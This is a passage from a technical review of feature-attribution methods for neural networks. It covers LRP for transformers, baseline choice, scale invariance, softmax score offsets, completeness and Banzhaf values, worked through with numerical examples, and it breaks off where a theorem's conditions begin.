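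| Treat x2 as a fixed weight | 8 | −2 | 4 | 10 |
| Split the 2 evenly | 7 | −1 | 4 | 10 |

Gradient × input breaks conservation because it double counts. In 2022, Ali and colleagues restored conservation by treating the attention weights as constants, like x2 in the second row. All the relevance then goes to the information v_i, and none to the tokens that determined the attention weights.

AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) uses the even split, sending half the relevance of each product to the attention weights and from there to the tokens that determine them. In the worked example, this gives 7 and −1, the same values as integrated gradients and the Shapley value.

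The even split does not always agree with those methods. For the product of three numbers a, b and c, it gives half the relevance to c and a quarter each to a and b if the program multiplies a by b first. If the program multiplies b by c first, a gets half and the other two get a quarter each. Integrated gradients from zero gives each factor a third in both cases. So under the even split, two programs that compute the same function can produce different attributions, even though both conserve relevance.

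The softmax, which turns raw attention scores into weights that add up to 1, also has a nonzero output when its inputs are zero, as the sigmoid does. If all n scores are zero, every weight is 1/n. A layer-by-layer decomposition therefore needs a rule for handling this part of the output.

### Activation functions, normalisation and position

Between the attention layers, transformers have fully connected layers, often with GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. For an input of 1, GELU outputs 0.841 and has a slope of 1.083. Using the slope would pass back 29% more relevance than arrived, whereas the LRP ratio f(z)/z passes back exactly the amount that arrived. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* notes that early versions of LRP for transformers left out this step and applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks.

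Layer normalisation causes the opposite problem. It subtracts the mean from a list of activations and divides the result by the standard deviation. Doubling all the activations also doubles the standard deviation, so the output stays the same. The output therefore has zero slope in the direction from zero to the current activations. As a result, the gradient × input attributions add up to zero, apart from the effect of a small constant that prevents division by zero, and nearly all the relevance disappears in one step. Ali and colleagues avoid this by treating the standard deviation as a fixed number, which turns the division into ordinary weights. AttnLRP passes the relevance through unchanged.

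Relevance can also be lost in a third way, through the codes that represent word order. Attention alone does not take order into account, so transformers also receive a code for each token's position. In some models, this code is a list of numbers added to the token's embedding. An explanation that reports only the token's share of the relevance leaves out the position's share. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) proves that ignoring the position codes breaks conservation, and proposes rules that assign relevance to positions too. It also finds that existing LRP rules do poorly on features that depend on position. That finding supports the paper's own proposal, so it may be biased, but the loss of relevance follows from arithmetic.

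So many special cases make LRP laborious to apply to each new kind of network. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) proposes defining the rules for elementary operations instead of whole layers. The software follows the record of operations that training libraries already keep, and normally waits at each operation until all the relevance from above has arrived. Such an approach would still need a rule for products, and if it used the even split, the order of multiplication would affect how much relevance each factor receives.

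None of these repairs removes the hidden baseline. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which uses LRP to find out which past values a forecasting model relies on, writes the transformer version as

R(x) = x × (modified gradient of the output)

The modifications change only the gradient. The factor x is still the input itself, not its difference from a chosen baseline, so the baseline is still zero, which for a language model means an embedding of zeros. Comparing a word with a different baseline, such as a mask token or another word, requires subtracting that baseline explicitly, as DeepLIFT does.

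## Do explanations change when inputs or outputs are rescaled?

An attribution with a built-in baseline of zero depends on the units of the data, because 0 °C and 0 °F are different temperatures. Suppose a model's output rises by 0.5 for every degree Celsius and the temperature is 20 °C. Gradient × input gives the temperature an attribution of 20 × 0.5 = 10. For an equivalent model that takes Fahrenheit input, the input is 68 and the slope is 0.5 / 1.8 ≈ 0.278 per degree, so the attribution is 18.9. In kelvins it would be about 147, although the prediction is the same in all three cases.

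Each number is the correct effect of warming from zero on its scale to 20 °C, but nobody chose those starting points. With a stated baseline of 10 °C (50 °F), integrated gradients gives the same result on both scales, 10 × 0.5 = 5 in Celsius and 18 × 0.278 ≈ 5 in Fahrenheit.

### Changing the unit and moving the zero

Most conversions between units multiply a feature by a number c and add another number d. From Celsius to Fahrenheit, c is 1.8 and d is 32. Sundararajan and Najmi, who also use temperature as their example, want such a conversion to leave attributions unchanged. The name for this property is affine scale invariance. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) writes it as

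A(x, b, F) = A(T(x), T(b), F∘T⁻¹)

Here A stands for the attributions and T for the conversion. The model F∘T⁻¹ converts its input back to the old units and then applies F. The baseline on the right is T(b), so the user has to convert the baseline along with the input.

Converting an input to different units changes its value from x_i to cx_i + d and its baseline from b_i to cb_i + d. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) proves that integrated gradients and the Shapley value both give the same attributions after such a conversion, provided the model is adjusted to keep its outputs the same. For integrated gradients, d cancels in the difference x_i − b_i, while c multiplies this difference and divides every slope, so it cancels too. The Shapley value uses only the model's outputs, which the conversion does not change.

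| Method | Larger or smaller unit (c) | Different zero point (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | changes | stays the same |
| Gradient × input | stays the same | changes |
| Integrated gradients, baseline left at zero | stays the same | changes |
| Integrated gradients, baseline converted | stays the same | stays the same |

Recording weight in grams instead of kilograms therefore leaves gradient × input unchanged, but it could move weight from the top of a plain-gradient ranking to the bottom.

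Standardising a feature is also an affine conversion. If temperatures average 15 °C with a standard deviation of 5 °C, then 20 °C becomes 1, the slope becomes 2.5, and gradient × input gives 2.5, which is the effect of warming from the average to 20 °C. Standardising moves the built-in baseline from zero to the mean, which helps to explain why it made zero-baseline methods work better in Koenen and Wright's simulations. Dividing every value by the largest one would leave the baseline at zero.

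This invariance applies only when the same function is expressed in different units. A network retrained on rescaled data may learn a different function. The invariance also does not cover nonlinear conversions, such as squares and logarithms. For x1 × x2² at (1, 1), integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros gives 1/3 to x1 and 2/3 to x2. If x2 is the side of a square field and the input is the field's area instead, the function becomes x1 × area, and each feature gets 1/2. The Shapley value is 1/2 for each feature in both versions, because it uses only the model's outputs with each feature at either its baseline or its actual value.

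Affine scale invariance also strengthens the case for the straight path used by integrated gradients. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) proves that, among methods that follow a single path on which no feature moves backwards, only integrated gradients both has this invariance and treats interchangeable features equally. Sundararajan and colleagues had argued that equal treatment alone was enough to single out the straight path, but the 2023 paper cites a criticism of that claim. The Shapley value, which averages over many paths, also has both properties, so they are not grounds for choosing between it and integrated gradients.

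### Two networks with identical predictions

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, tested how moving the zero affects explanations of images. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLUs on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. Then they constructed a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that black is −1 and white is 0. They kept all the weights and changed only the biases of the first layer:

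new bias = old bias − Σ_i w_i m_i

Here m_i is the amount added to pixel i, which is −1 for every pixel. The new biases cancel the shift, so the two networks have the same activations, outputs and gradients for every digit. Both classify 98.3% of the digits correctly. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should give the same explanation for both networks, a requirement they call input invariance.

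| Method | Same map for both networks? |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | yes |
| Guided backpropagation and PatternNet | yes |
| Gradient × input | no |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero baseline | no |
| Integrated gradients, black-image baseline | yes |
| LRP, as deep Taylor decomposition with a root point of zero | no |
| PatternAttribution | yes |

Guided backpropagation and PatternNet passed because, like the plain gradient, they do not multiply by the input. Averaging any of these methods' explanations over noisy copies of the image did not change whether the method passed.

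The all-zero baseline fails because it is a black image for the first network and a white image for the second. Integrated gradients assigns zero attribution to pixels that match the baseline, so the black background gets none in the first map and the white strokes get none in the second.

Kindermans and colleagues defined the black image by the smallest pixel value in the dataset. This value falls from 0 to −1 along with the images, so x_i − b_i stays the same. The difference does change if the shift varies across the image. They added a checkerboard to every image and again adjusted the biases to cancel it. The black baseline still had the same value at every pixel, so the difference between image and baseline now contained the checkerboard, which appeared in the attribution map. Among the methods that try to divide the output among the inputs, only PatternAttribution gave explanations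 that stayed the same. It finds each neuron's root point from the covariance between the neuron's inputs and its output, and adding a constant to the inputs does not change this covariance.

They also showed how to plant a picture of one's choice in an explanation. To make gradient × input return the attribution s_i at pixel i of a particular image, they calculated the shift

m_i = s_i / (∂F/∂x_i) − x_i

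To give a pixel with a value of 1 and a slope of 2 an attribution of 2.4, the shift must be 2.4 / 2 − 1 = 0.2, since (1 + 0.2) × 2 = 2.4. Kindermans and colleagues used a hand-drawn cat as the target and limited the shift at each pixel to between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit remained visible. The cat appeared in the maps from gradient × input, LRP and integrated gradients with either baseline. They accept that a person would notice a cat in the explanation of a digit, but they worry more about audio and text, where people cannot easily check an explanation by eye.

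### Moving the baseline with the data

In all these failures, the input and the model changed to the new coordinates, but the baseline did not. In the worked example, suppose the dataset lists x1 with 5 added, so that the input (2, 1) becomes (7, 1), and the model subtracts the 5 before computing f.

| Baseline as recorded | Baseline in the old coordinates | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (−5, 0) | 24.5 | −3.5 | 21 |
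| (5, 0) | (0, 0) | 7 | −1 | 6 |

If the baseline stays at zeros, the attribution of x2 changes even though x2 was not shifted. Converting the baseline restores the original attributions of 7 and −1.

Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, replied to Kindermans and colleagues that it is unfair to compare a black baseline that shifts with the images with a zero baseline that stays fixed. When Tan shifted the zero baseline by the same amount as the images, integrated gradients produced the original map again.

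Tan also reports that this remedy failed for a cross-shaped shift. That conflicts with affine scale invariance, which allows every pixel its own shift. If the biases cancel the cross exactly and the baseline contains the same cross, every difference x_i − b_i and every slope along the line stays the same. The biases may not have cancelled the cross, because a convolutional layer uses the same bias at every position and so cannot compensate for a shift that varies across the image. Tan's theoretical argument for the failure considers only images whose pixels all have the same value, and the converted line no longer runs through such images.

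A baseline computed from the data or the model adjusts to the shift automatically. Tan proposes one such baseline, the input for which the network's class probabilities are most even. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) repeated the uniform shift on a convolutional network for synthetic geoscience data. Deep SHAP and PatternAttribution gave similar results before and after the shift because both use the training data to determine how important a feature is. Gradient × input and most LRP rules were sensitive to the shift.

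*Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (2023) extends the idea to other transformations that do not change a model's prediction, such as renumbering the nodes of a graph.

The experiment by Kindermans and colleagues is therefore good evidence against using zero as a default baseline, but weak evidence against integrated gradients. They acknowledge that normalising the data to undo the shift would have fixed many of the methods, but object that this only works for shifts someone has anticipated. The problem can arise in practice because image software often subtracts the average colour from a photograph before the network receives it, so zero represents the average colour instead of black. Two teams can both report a zero baseline and mean different images, so it is safer to state the baseline in the original units.

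### Adding the same amount to every class score

An explanation can also depend on the scale of the output. A classifier calculates a score z_i for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Adding the same amount g to every class score multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax by exp(g), so the probabilities stay the same. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that g can be any function of the input. Adding g also adds its gradient to the gradient of every class score, so a score's gradient can be changed arbitrarily without changing any prediction. They conclude that a class score and its gradient are meaningless on their own.

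Here are two networks with two classes, explained at (1, 1) with a baseline of zeros. The second comes from the first by adding g = −3x1 + 5x2 to both scores:

| Network | Score of class A | Score of class B | Attributions for score A | Attributions for A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3x1 + x2 | x1 + x2 | 3 and 1 | 2 and 0 |
| Altered | 6x2 | −2x1 + 6x2 | 0 and 6 | 2 and 0 |

Both networks give class A a probability of 88%, and in both only x1 affects the probabilities. Yet an explanation of A's score gives x1 most of the credit in the original network and none in the altered one. The difference between the two scores avoids this problem because g cancels:

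(z_A + g) − (z_B + g) = z_A − z_B = log(p_A / p_B)

The right-hand side shows that the difference depends only on the probabilities. Evidence that supports both classes equally, such as x2 in the original network, does not affect it. In a photograph, fur might raise the scores for "cat" and "dog" by the same amount, and so get no credit for the choice between them.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) alters the image network VGG19 in a way that changes its pre-softmax scores but not its output probabilities. Heatmaps computed from the scores changed, while those computed from the probabilities did not. Training does not prevent this, because the usual training loss depends on the scores only through the probabilities. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two training runs could therefore produce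 networks with the same probabilities but very different score gradients.

An offset shared by all the output scores has also caused problems in practice. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, found that GPT-2's raw score for the next word is typically around −100. LRP divides this score among the inputs, so its attributions add up to about −100 and mostly reflect the offset. The sum was negative on 99.5% of examples, and the heatmaps were inverted. AttnLRP passed the paper's removal test on only 6% of examples, while a random ranking would pass on about half. Chen and colleagues solve the problem by subtracting the average score over the vocabulary or, where there is a natural alternative word, by explaining the difference between the two words' scores.

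Score gradients often highlight the right object, which is puzzling if they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this happens because a class score also acts as a rough model of what images of that class look like. In their experiments, training a network to improve this implicit model made its gradients more structured, and worsening the model made them less structured. A plausible map of score gradients may therefore show what is typical of the class instead of what the network used to distinguish it from other classes. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend that removal tests measure the change in probability or accuracy instead of the change in score.

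### Probability or log-odds?

A score difference compares a class with one specific alternative. When there is no specific alternative, we can use the class's log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), to compare it with all the others together. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the log-odds unchanged too.

Suppose the log-odds are 0 at the baseline, which is a probability of 50%, and two features add 6 and 3. The log-odds rise to 9 and the probability to 99.99%.

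| Method | Explained output | First feature | Second feature | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients or Shapley value | log-odds | 6 | 3 | 67:33 |
| Integrated gradients | probability | 0.333 | 0.167 | 67:33 |
| Shapley value | probability | 0.272 | 0.227 | 54:46 |
| Gradient × input | probability | 0.0007 | 0.0004 | 67:33 |

The Shapley value changes because either feature alone brings the probability close to 100%. If the stronger feature switches first, the probability rises from 50% to 99.8%, and the weaker one can add almost nothing. If the weaker feature switches first, the probability rises to 95.3%, and the stronger one adds less than 5 percentage points. Whichever feature comes first gets most of the credit, so averaging over both orders brings their Shapley values close together. If the features added only 0.06 and 0.03 to the log-odds, the probability would rise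 almost linearly with the log-odds, and the ratio of Shapley values would also be about 2:1.

Integrated gradients changes both features at the same time. By the chain rule, the slope of the probability for each feature is

∂p/∂x_i = p(1 − p) × ∂(log-odds)/∂x_i

At any point on the line, the factor p(1 − p) is the same for both features, so it cannot change the ratio of their attributions. More generally, if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the attributions are proportional to the feature values. Sundararajan and Najmi call this property proportionality, and Feng and colleagues describe it as desirable in computer vision.

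The attributions in the last row of the table also have the right ratio, but they add up to only about 0.001, although the probability rose by 0.5. This is the saturation problem again, since p(1 − p) is close to zero when the network is confident.

Integrated gradients can divide the attribution between inputs differently when the output is a probability instead of a log-odds. Suppose the output of the worked example, f, is a log-odds. It rises from 4 at the baseline (0, 0) to 10 at (2, 1), and the attributions are 7 for x1 and −1 for x2. The corresponding probability rises by only about 0.018, from 98.2% to 99.995%, and its attributions are about 0.024 and −0.006. The attribution for x1 is now about 4 times the size of the one for x2, instead of 7 times. This is because the probability changes mostly near the baseline, where the slope for x2 is most negative, and then levels off, while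 the log-odds keep rising along the rest of the line.

The choice of scale should depend on the purpose of the explanation. A rise from 50% to 95.3% equals a rise from 95.3% to 99.8% in log-odds, but is ten times as large in probability. A doctor who wants to know what raised a patient's risk will probably think in percentage points. Log-odds are more useful for studying how a network weighs evidence, since effects on that scale do not shrink merely because the predicted probability is already near 0% or 100%.

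Log-probability is another common choice, but its slope also shrinks as the network becomes confident. Its slope is 1 − p times the slope of the log-odds, where p is the probability, so at a probability of 99.9% it is a thousand times smaller than the log-odds slope. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) shows this shrinkage for methods that trace an output to training examples, and the same algebra applies to input features.

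No single output suited every method in tests on image networks. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), methods that average gradients along a path did better when they explained scores. Methods based on class activation maps, which combine the responses of a late layer, did better with probabilities. Results for simple gradient methods fluctuated.

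### What should a language model's explanation explain?

Sarpong and Commey point out that a language model produces a sequence, so there is no single output to explain. An explanation could target, for example, the score of one token, the probability of the whole answer or whether the answer is correct.

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) measured how much the choice of output affects the explanation of a single token. The study used 120 factual questions and OLMoE, a language model that sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. For each answer token, it applied integrated gradients, with a baseline of zero embeddings, to the token's score, log-probability and probability, and compared the resulting rankings of the prompt tokens.

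| Outputs compared | Rank correlation | Overlap among the top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Score and log-probability | 0.57 | 60% |
| Score and probability | 0.62 | 54% |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 43% |

The last row may seem surprising, because probability and log-probability rise and fall together. At any single point, the gradient of the probability p is p times the gradient of the log-probability, so gradient × input would rank the tokens identically for both. Integrated gradients can rank them differently because it averages gradients over the whole line from the baseline to the input, and p changes along that line. The average for the probability gives more weight to the parts of the line where p is larger.

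The results come from one model and answers of at most 16 tokens. Some of the disagreement may be numerical error, since integrated gradients often failed to add up to the right total on this model. Still, the choice of output mattered about as much as the choice of which tokens could receive attribution, for which Nguyen found a correlation of 0.63.

He also cites Yin and Neubig (2022), who found that explaining why a model produced one word rather than another gives more interpretable attributions than explaining the first word alone. Stopping at the score also limits research on a model's internal parts. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which attributes scores to such parts, acknowledges that it misses those that suppress an answer.

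When a whole sentence is being explained, the output is usually the log-probability of its exact wording. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) warns that removing part of a prompt may lead the model to express the same idea in other words. The log-probability of the original wording then falls sharply, so the removed part looks essential even though the meaning of the answer has not changed.

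Researchers sometimes compare explanation methods that are applied to different outputs. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) uses gradient × input and integrated gradients to explain the next word's raw score, but uses a method that erases words to explain its probability. Any difference between the erasure results and the others could come from the method or from the output, and separating the two would require applying all the methods to the same output.

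## Must attributions add up to the output?

Once we have chosen an output, a scale and a baseline, we can check whether the attributions add up to the output or to its change from the baseline. In the worked example, f is 10 at the input (2, 1) and 4 at the baseline (0, 0), so the change is 6. Integrated gradients gives 7 and −1, which add up to the change. Gradient × input gives 8 and 0, which add up to neither the change nor the output. There are four possible causes of such a mismatch, and some are harmless, so a total of 8 for an output of 10 does not necessarily indicate a bug.

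### Four reasons for a mismatch

| Reason | Example | Is it a defect? | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output at the baseline is not zero | Integrated gradients sums to 6 for an output of 10 | No | Run the model on the baseline and add its output, here 4 |
| The integral has too few steps | 20 steps give 6.1 instead of 6 | Yes, a numerical one | Double the steps and see whether the residual roughly halves |
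| The list leaves out bias or error terms | LRP gives a feature 11 for an output of 1 | Yes, unless the authors state the omission | Add the missing terms back |
| The method does not divide up a total | Gradient × input sums to 8 | No, unless someone presents it as a division of the output | Read the formula |

The output at the baseline is often far from zero. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, show this with DETR, a network that draws boxes around the objects in a photograph. When they gave it a black image, it still produced boxes and class scores. Sundararajan and colleagues had advised users to pick a baseline with a score near zero. Cui and Fan reply that this works mainly for classifiers, because the softmax pushes most class probabilities towards zero. Nothing pushes box coordinates towards zero, so attributions for the left edge of a box explain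 how far the edge moved from its position for the black image, and they cannot add up to the position itself.

In the worked example, m steps give a total of 6 + 2/m instead of 6, so doubling the number of steps halves the error. The total is too high because the slope of f increases linearly from 4 to 8 along the line from the baseline to the input, and the method takes the slope at the end of each step, where it is highest. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, found the same halving with their variant of integrated gradients, which takes known causal links between features into account. In the worked example, taking the slope at the middle of each step would give exactly 6, even with a single step, because the slope increases linearly.

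Omitted terms are easy to overlook because the attributions can still be calculated correctly. For ReLU(x − 10) at x = 11, LRP gives 11 to x and −10 to the bias. These add up to the output of 1, but a chart of the features alone would show only the 11.

Explanations in terms of concepts, such as "wheels" or "fur", can leave out an error term instead. These methods compress the activations of a layer into a few concept scores and then reconstruct the activations from the scores. The attributions describe the reconstructed network, whose output may differ from the original. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, split the mismatch into two errors:

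- The fidelity error is the gap between the original output and the reconstructed network's output.
- The additivity error is the gap between the reconstructed network's output and the total of the baseline value and the attributions.

On a single input, these gaps can partly cancel. If the original output is 10, the reconstructed output is 9 and the attributions add up to 9.5, their total is only 0.5 away from the original output, although the reconstruction is off by 1. Better attributions would not reduce that reconstruction error. Kůr and colleagues prove that the additivity error disappears if the output is a weighted sum of the concept scores plus a constant. In that case, gradient × input and removing one concept at a time also give the same attributions.

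Whether the 8 from gradient × input is an error depends on what we wanted to compute. If we wanted integrated gradients and took only one step, the excess of 2 is a numerical error, and more steps will remove it. If we wanted a quick estimate of how the output changes when each feature is set to zero, the excess is not an error.

### The case for completeness

Completeness prevents a method from losing part of an effect or counting it twice. For example, gradient × input gives zero to the only feature in 1 − ReLU(1 − x) where the function is saturated, which a complete method cannot do. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove more generally that if only one feature affects a model's output, a method must give that feature the whole change from the baseline, provided the method is complete and gives zero to every feature that never affects the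 output.

Completeness also makes each attribution an amount of the output, in the same units. In the climate study by Mamalakis and colleagues, a map that divides the 1.3 °C of warming among the inputs should add up to 1.3 °C.

It may seem more natural to ask for attributions that add up to the output itself, without any baseline. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove in a few lines that this is impossible if irrelevant features get zero:

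1. Take a model that outputs 4 for every input.
2. No feature affects the output, so every attribution is zero.
3. The attributions add up to 0, but they should add up to 4.

The contradiction disappears if the attributions only have to add up to the change from a baseline, because a constant model's output never changes. It also disappears if the explanation gives constants a separate entry, as some versions of LRP do for biases. The proof only rules out assigning the whole output to the features. In the worked example, the constant 4 can't be assigned to any feature.

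Taimeskhanov and Garreau nevertheless consider completeness too restrictive when combined with zero attribution for irrelevant features. They add the conditions that the attributions for a sum of two models must be the sum of their attributions, and that a small change in a model's outputs must not change the attributions much. Any method that meets all four conditions gives attributions equal to the slope times the difference from the baseline, plus a remainder. Their bound on the remainder is zero for a linear model and grows with the model's curvature and the number of features. Methods that meet the four conditions must therefore give similar attributions for a nearly linear model with few features. For an image network, the bound may be too loose to be useful because a photograph has so many pixels.

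### Can the residual measure the quality of an explanation?

Cui and Fan propose judging explanations by the residual, which they call the attribution error. They object to the usual tests because comparing a heatmap with the object a person sees assumes that the network recognises objects as people do, and removing pixels destroys the relationships between pixels that carry much of the information. The residual avoids both problems, and they argue that a small enough residual is sufficient reason to consider a method effective.

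Their experiments show that the residual is good at finding numerical problems. They sampled 5,000 ImageNet photographs and explained the class scores of the image network VGG using the activations at five stages of the network. LayerCAM, an established method, multiplies each activation by its slope and discards negative slopes. Cui and Fan compared it with a version that keeps negative slopes and with integrated gradients from a black image:

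| Method | Residual at the earliest stage | Residual at the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | 287.7 | 17.1 |
| LayerCAM with negative slopes kept | 9.3 | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients, 256 steps | 0.18 | 0.13 |

Most of LayerCAM's residual seems to come from discarding negative slopes, and most of the rest from using a single step. The comparison is rough because the methods have different baselines. LayerCAM compares the activations with zero, while the paper's version of integrated gradients compares them with the activations for a black image.

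The residual also showed that 256 steps can be too few. In tests on DETR, after the researchers reran the worst cases with 2,000 steps, integrated gradients still had a residual of 0.27 for class probabilities when it used features from an early part of the network, compared with 0.03 for later features. A residual of 0.27 is large because a probability cannot change by more than 1.

However, the residual is a poor measure of an attribution's quality. In the worked example, the baselines (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) give attributions of (7, −1), (4, 0) and (9, 1), all with a residual of zero. Cui and Fan could accept this result, since they allow any baseline as long as the explanation states it. But the residual doesn't distinguish good attributions from bad ones for a single baseline either. With (0, 0), the attributions (7, −1), (3, 3) and (106, −100) all add up to 6, so each has a residual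 of zero. The residual would also be zero for a rule that attributed the whole change in output to the top left pixel of every photograph.

Checking the sum of the attributions can miss numerical errors that cancel. For x1² − x2² at (1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, the exact integrated gradients are 1 and −1. Approximating the integral with a single step, using the gradient at the input, gives 2 and −2. Both pairs add up to 0, the correct change in output, but the single-step attributions are twice as large as they should be.

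A large residual is therefore evidence against an explanation that is supposed to be complete, but a small one is only weak evidence for it. We need another criterion to choose between complete methods.

### Influence instead of attribution

Someone who wants to change an output needs to know how strongly it responds to each feature, and these responses need not add up to any particular total. In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) call this response influence, and use attribution to mean the amount of the output that belongs to a feature. They reject completeness as a requirement for measures of influence.

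Their own measure averages the slope over a distribution P of inputs that the user chooses, such as all photographs of cats:

influence of feature i = E_{x∼P} [∂F/∂x_i (x)]

They prove that it is the only measure that satisfies three axioms:

- In a linear model, the influence of a feature is its weight.
- The influence depends only on the slopes at inputs that P can produce.
- If P is a mixture of several distributions, the influence is the corresponding weighted average.

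The axiom about linear models rules out completeness. For 3x1 − 2x2, the influences are 3 and −2 at every input. They always add up to 1, but the output increases by 4 when the input changes from (0, 0) to (2, 1).

Influence and attribution can still be closely related. If P is uniform on the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), the influences in the worked example are 3.5 and −1. Multiplying them by the changes in the features, 2 and 1, gives the integrated gradients, 7 and −1.

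For each of five ImageNet classes, Leino and colleagues reduced one layer of the image network VGG16 to the units with the strongest positive and negative influence. They then used the reduced network to recognise that class. The reduced network found 71% of the chainsaws, compared with 14% for the full network, and neither made any false identifications. Results for the other four classes also improved.

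The researchers picked the number of units that gave the best result, which makes these figures look better than they otherwise would. Selecting units by influence worked better than selecting them by activation level, but the researchers did not compare it with selection by a complete method. Still, the selection needed only a ranking of the units, so it made no difference whether the influences added up.

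### What a mismatch can reveal

A common way to measure a feature's effect is to set the feature to its baseline value and see how far the output falls. These effects often don't add up to the total change in output, and the mismatch is informative. Suppose a loan applicant has both a guarantor and collateral, and a bank either approves the loan (output 1) or rejects it (output 0). The bank's rule is an AND if it requires both and an OR if it accepts either.

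| Function | Total change | Effects of removing one feature at a time | Their sum | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| OR | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Worked example | 6 | 8 and 0 | 8 | 7 and −1 |

The Shapley values are the same for both banks, even though losing the guarantor means losing the loan at the first bank and makes no difference at the second as long as the collateral remains. Removing one feature at a time correctly shows the effect of losing the guarantor in both cases.

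For two features, the sum of the removal effects exceeds the total change by

F(x1, x2) − F(x1, b2) − F(b1, x2) + F(b1, b2)

This expression is zero if the model just adds up separate effects of its features. It is 1 for the AND and −1 for the OR. In the worked example, it is 10 − 10 − 2 + 4 = 2, which is the value of the product x1x2. A complete method has to divide this 2 between the features, so a reader can no longer see that it came from an interaction.

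With more features, interactions can cancel. If a model adds an AND of two features to an OR of two others, the removal effects add up to 2 + 0 = 2, which equals the total change even though every feature interacts with another.

Cui and Fan use a version of the AND example to argue against removal. A child needs both parents, so without the father there is no child, and he seems to deserve all the credit. This is a good objection to reading removal effects as shares of the credit, but not to using them to find out what happens if something is missing.

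### Banzhaf values

Leino and colleagues also point out that completeness is optional in the theory of cooperative games, from which the Shapley value comes. They cite Philip Straffin's analysis of two measures of voting power, only one of which is complete. Straffin proved that the right measure depends on how independent the voters are of each other.

The Banzhaf value is a well-known measure that is not complete. It switches feature i from its baseline to its actual value in every possible setting of the other features and gives all the settings equal weight:

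Banzhaf value of feature i = (1/2^(n−1)) × Σ over all subsets S of the other features [F(S and i switched) − F(S switched)]

In an AND of three features, switching one feature on changes the output only if the other two are on. That is one of the four possible settings of the other two, so each feature has a Banzhaf value of 1/4, and the values sum to 3/4. The Shapley value instead averages over the orders in which the features can be switched on. A feature changes the output only if it comes last, which happens in a third of the orders, so each feature has a Shapley value of 1/3, and the values sum to 1.

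We can also get both numbers from the chance that the other two features are on. If each is independently on with probability p, both are on with probability p². The Banzhaf value sets p to 1/2, which gives 1/4. The Shapley value averages p² over all values of p between 0 and 1, which gives 1/3.

The sum of the Banzhaf values can also be too high. If the output is 1 when at least two of three features are on, switching one feature on changes the output in two of the four settings of the other two, so each value is 1/2 and the sum is 1.5. For an AND of ten features, the sum is only 10/512, or about 0.02. These values are correct, because each feature changes the output only when the other nine are all on, which is one of their 512 possible settings. But the values are little help in deciding how to divide an output of 1 among the features.

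### Totals and local slopes conflict

Requiring completeness can prevent attributions from describing how the model behaves near the input. Taimeskhanov and Garreau give the example of an output that jumps from 0 to 1 when x1 crosses zero. When x1 is below zero at the baseline and far above zero at the input, a complete method has to attribute 1 to x1, because the output differs by 1 between the two points. A purely local method attributes 0 to x1, because small changes to x1 near the input don't affect the output.

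Srinivas and Fleuret proved a related result in earlier work on what they call the full gradient. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) summarise it as a conflict between completeness and a kind of stability called weak dependence. In a piecewise linear model, such as a ReLU network, a weakly dependent method computes its attributions from the weights alone. The plain gradient is weakly dependent because it is constant within each linear region.

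A model that outputs 3x shows the conflict between weak dependence and completeness. Its weight is 3 at both x = 1 and x = 2, so a weakly dependent method must give x the same attribution at both points. But the output rises from the baseline of zero by 3 at x = 1 and by 6 at x = 2, so a complete method must give x attributions of 3 and 6. No list of attributions to the input features can satisfy both requirements.

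The full gradient gets around this by adding the slopes with respect to the biases. For a ReLU network with biases c_j,

F(x) = Σ_i x_i × ∂F/∂x_i + Σ_j c_j × ∂F/∂c_j

Within each linear region, the slopes depend only on the weights, and together with the inputs and biases they account for the whole output. For ReLU(x − 10) at x = 11, the input term is 11 and the bias term is −10, which add up to the output of 1. There is no explicit baseline, but this is consistent with the proof about constant models because the biases receive part of the output. The drawback is that we need a further rule to show the biases' contributions on a photograph, because biases belong to neurons and must be assigned to pixels.

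### The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a stronger result about what we can infer from complete attributions. Suppose someone sees the attributions for an input and wants to know how the model responds if feature j changes by up to δ in either direction. There are two candidate answers, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. The theorem has three conditions:

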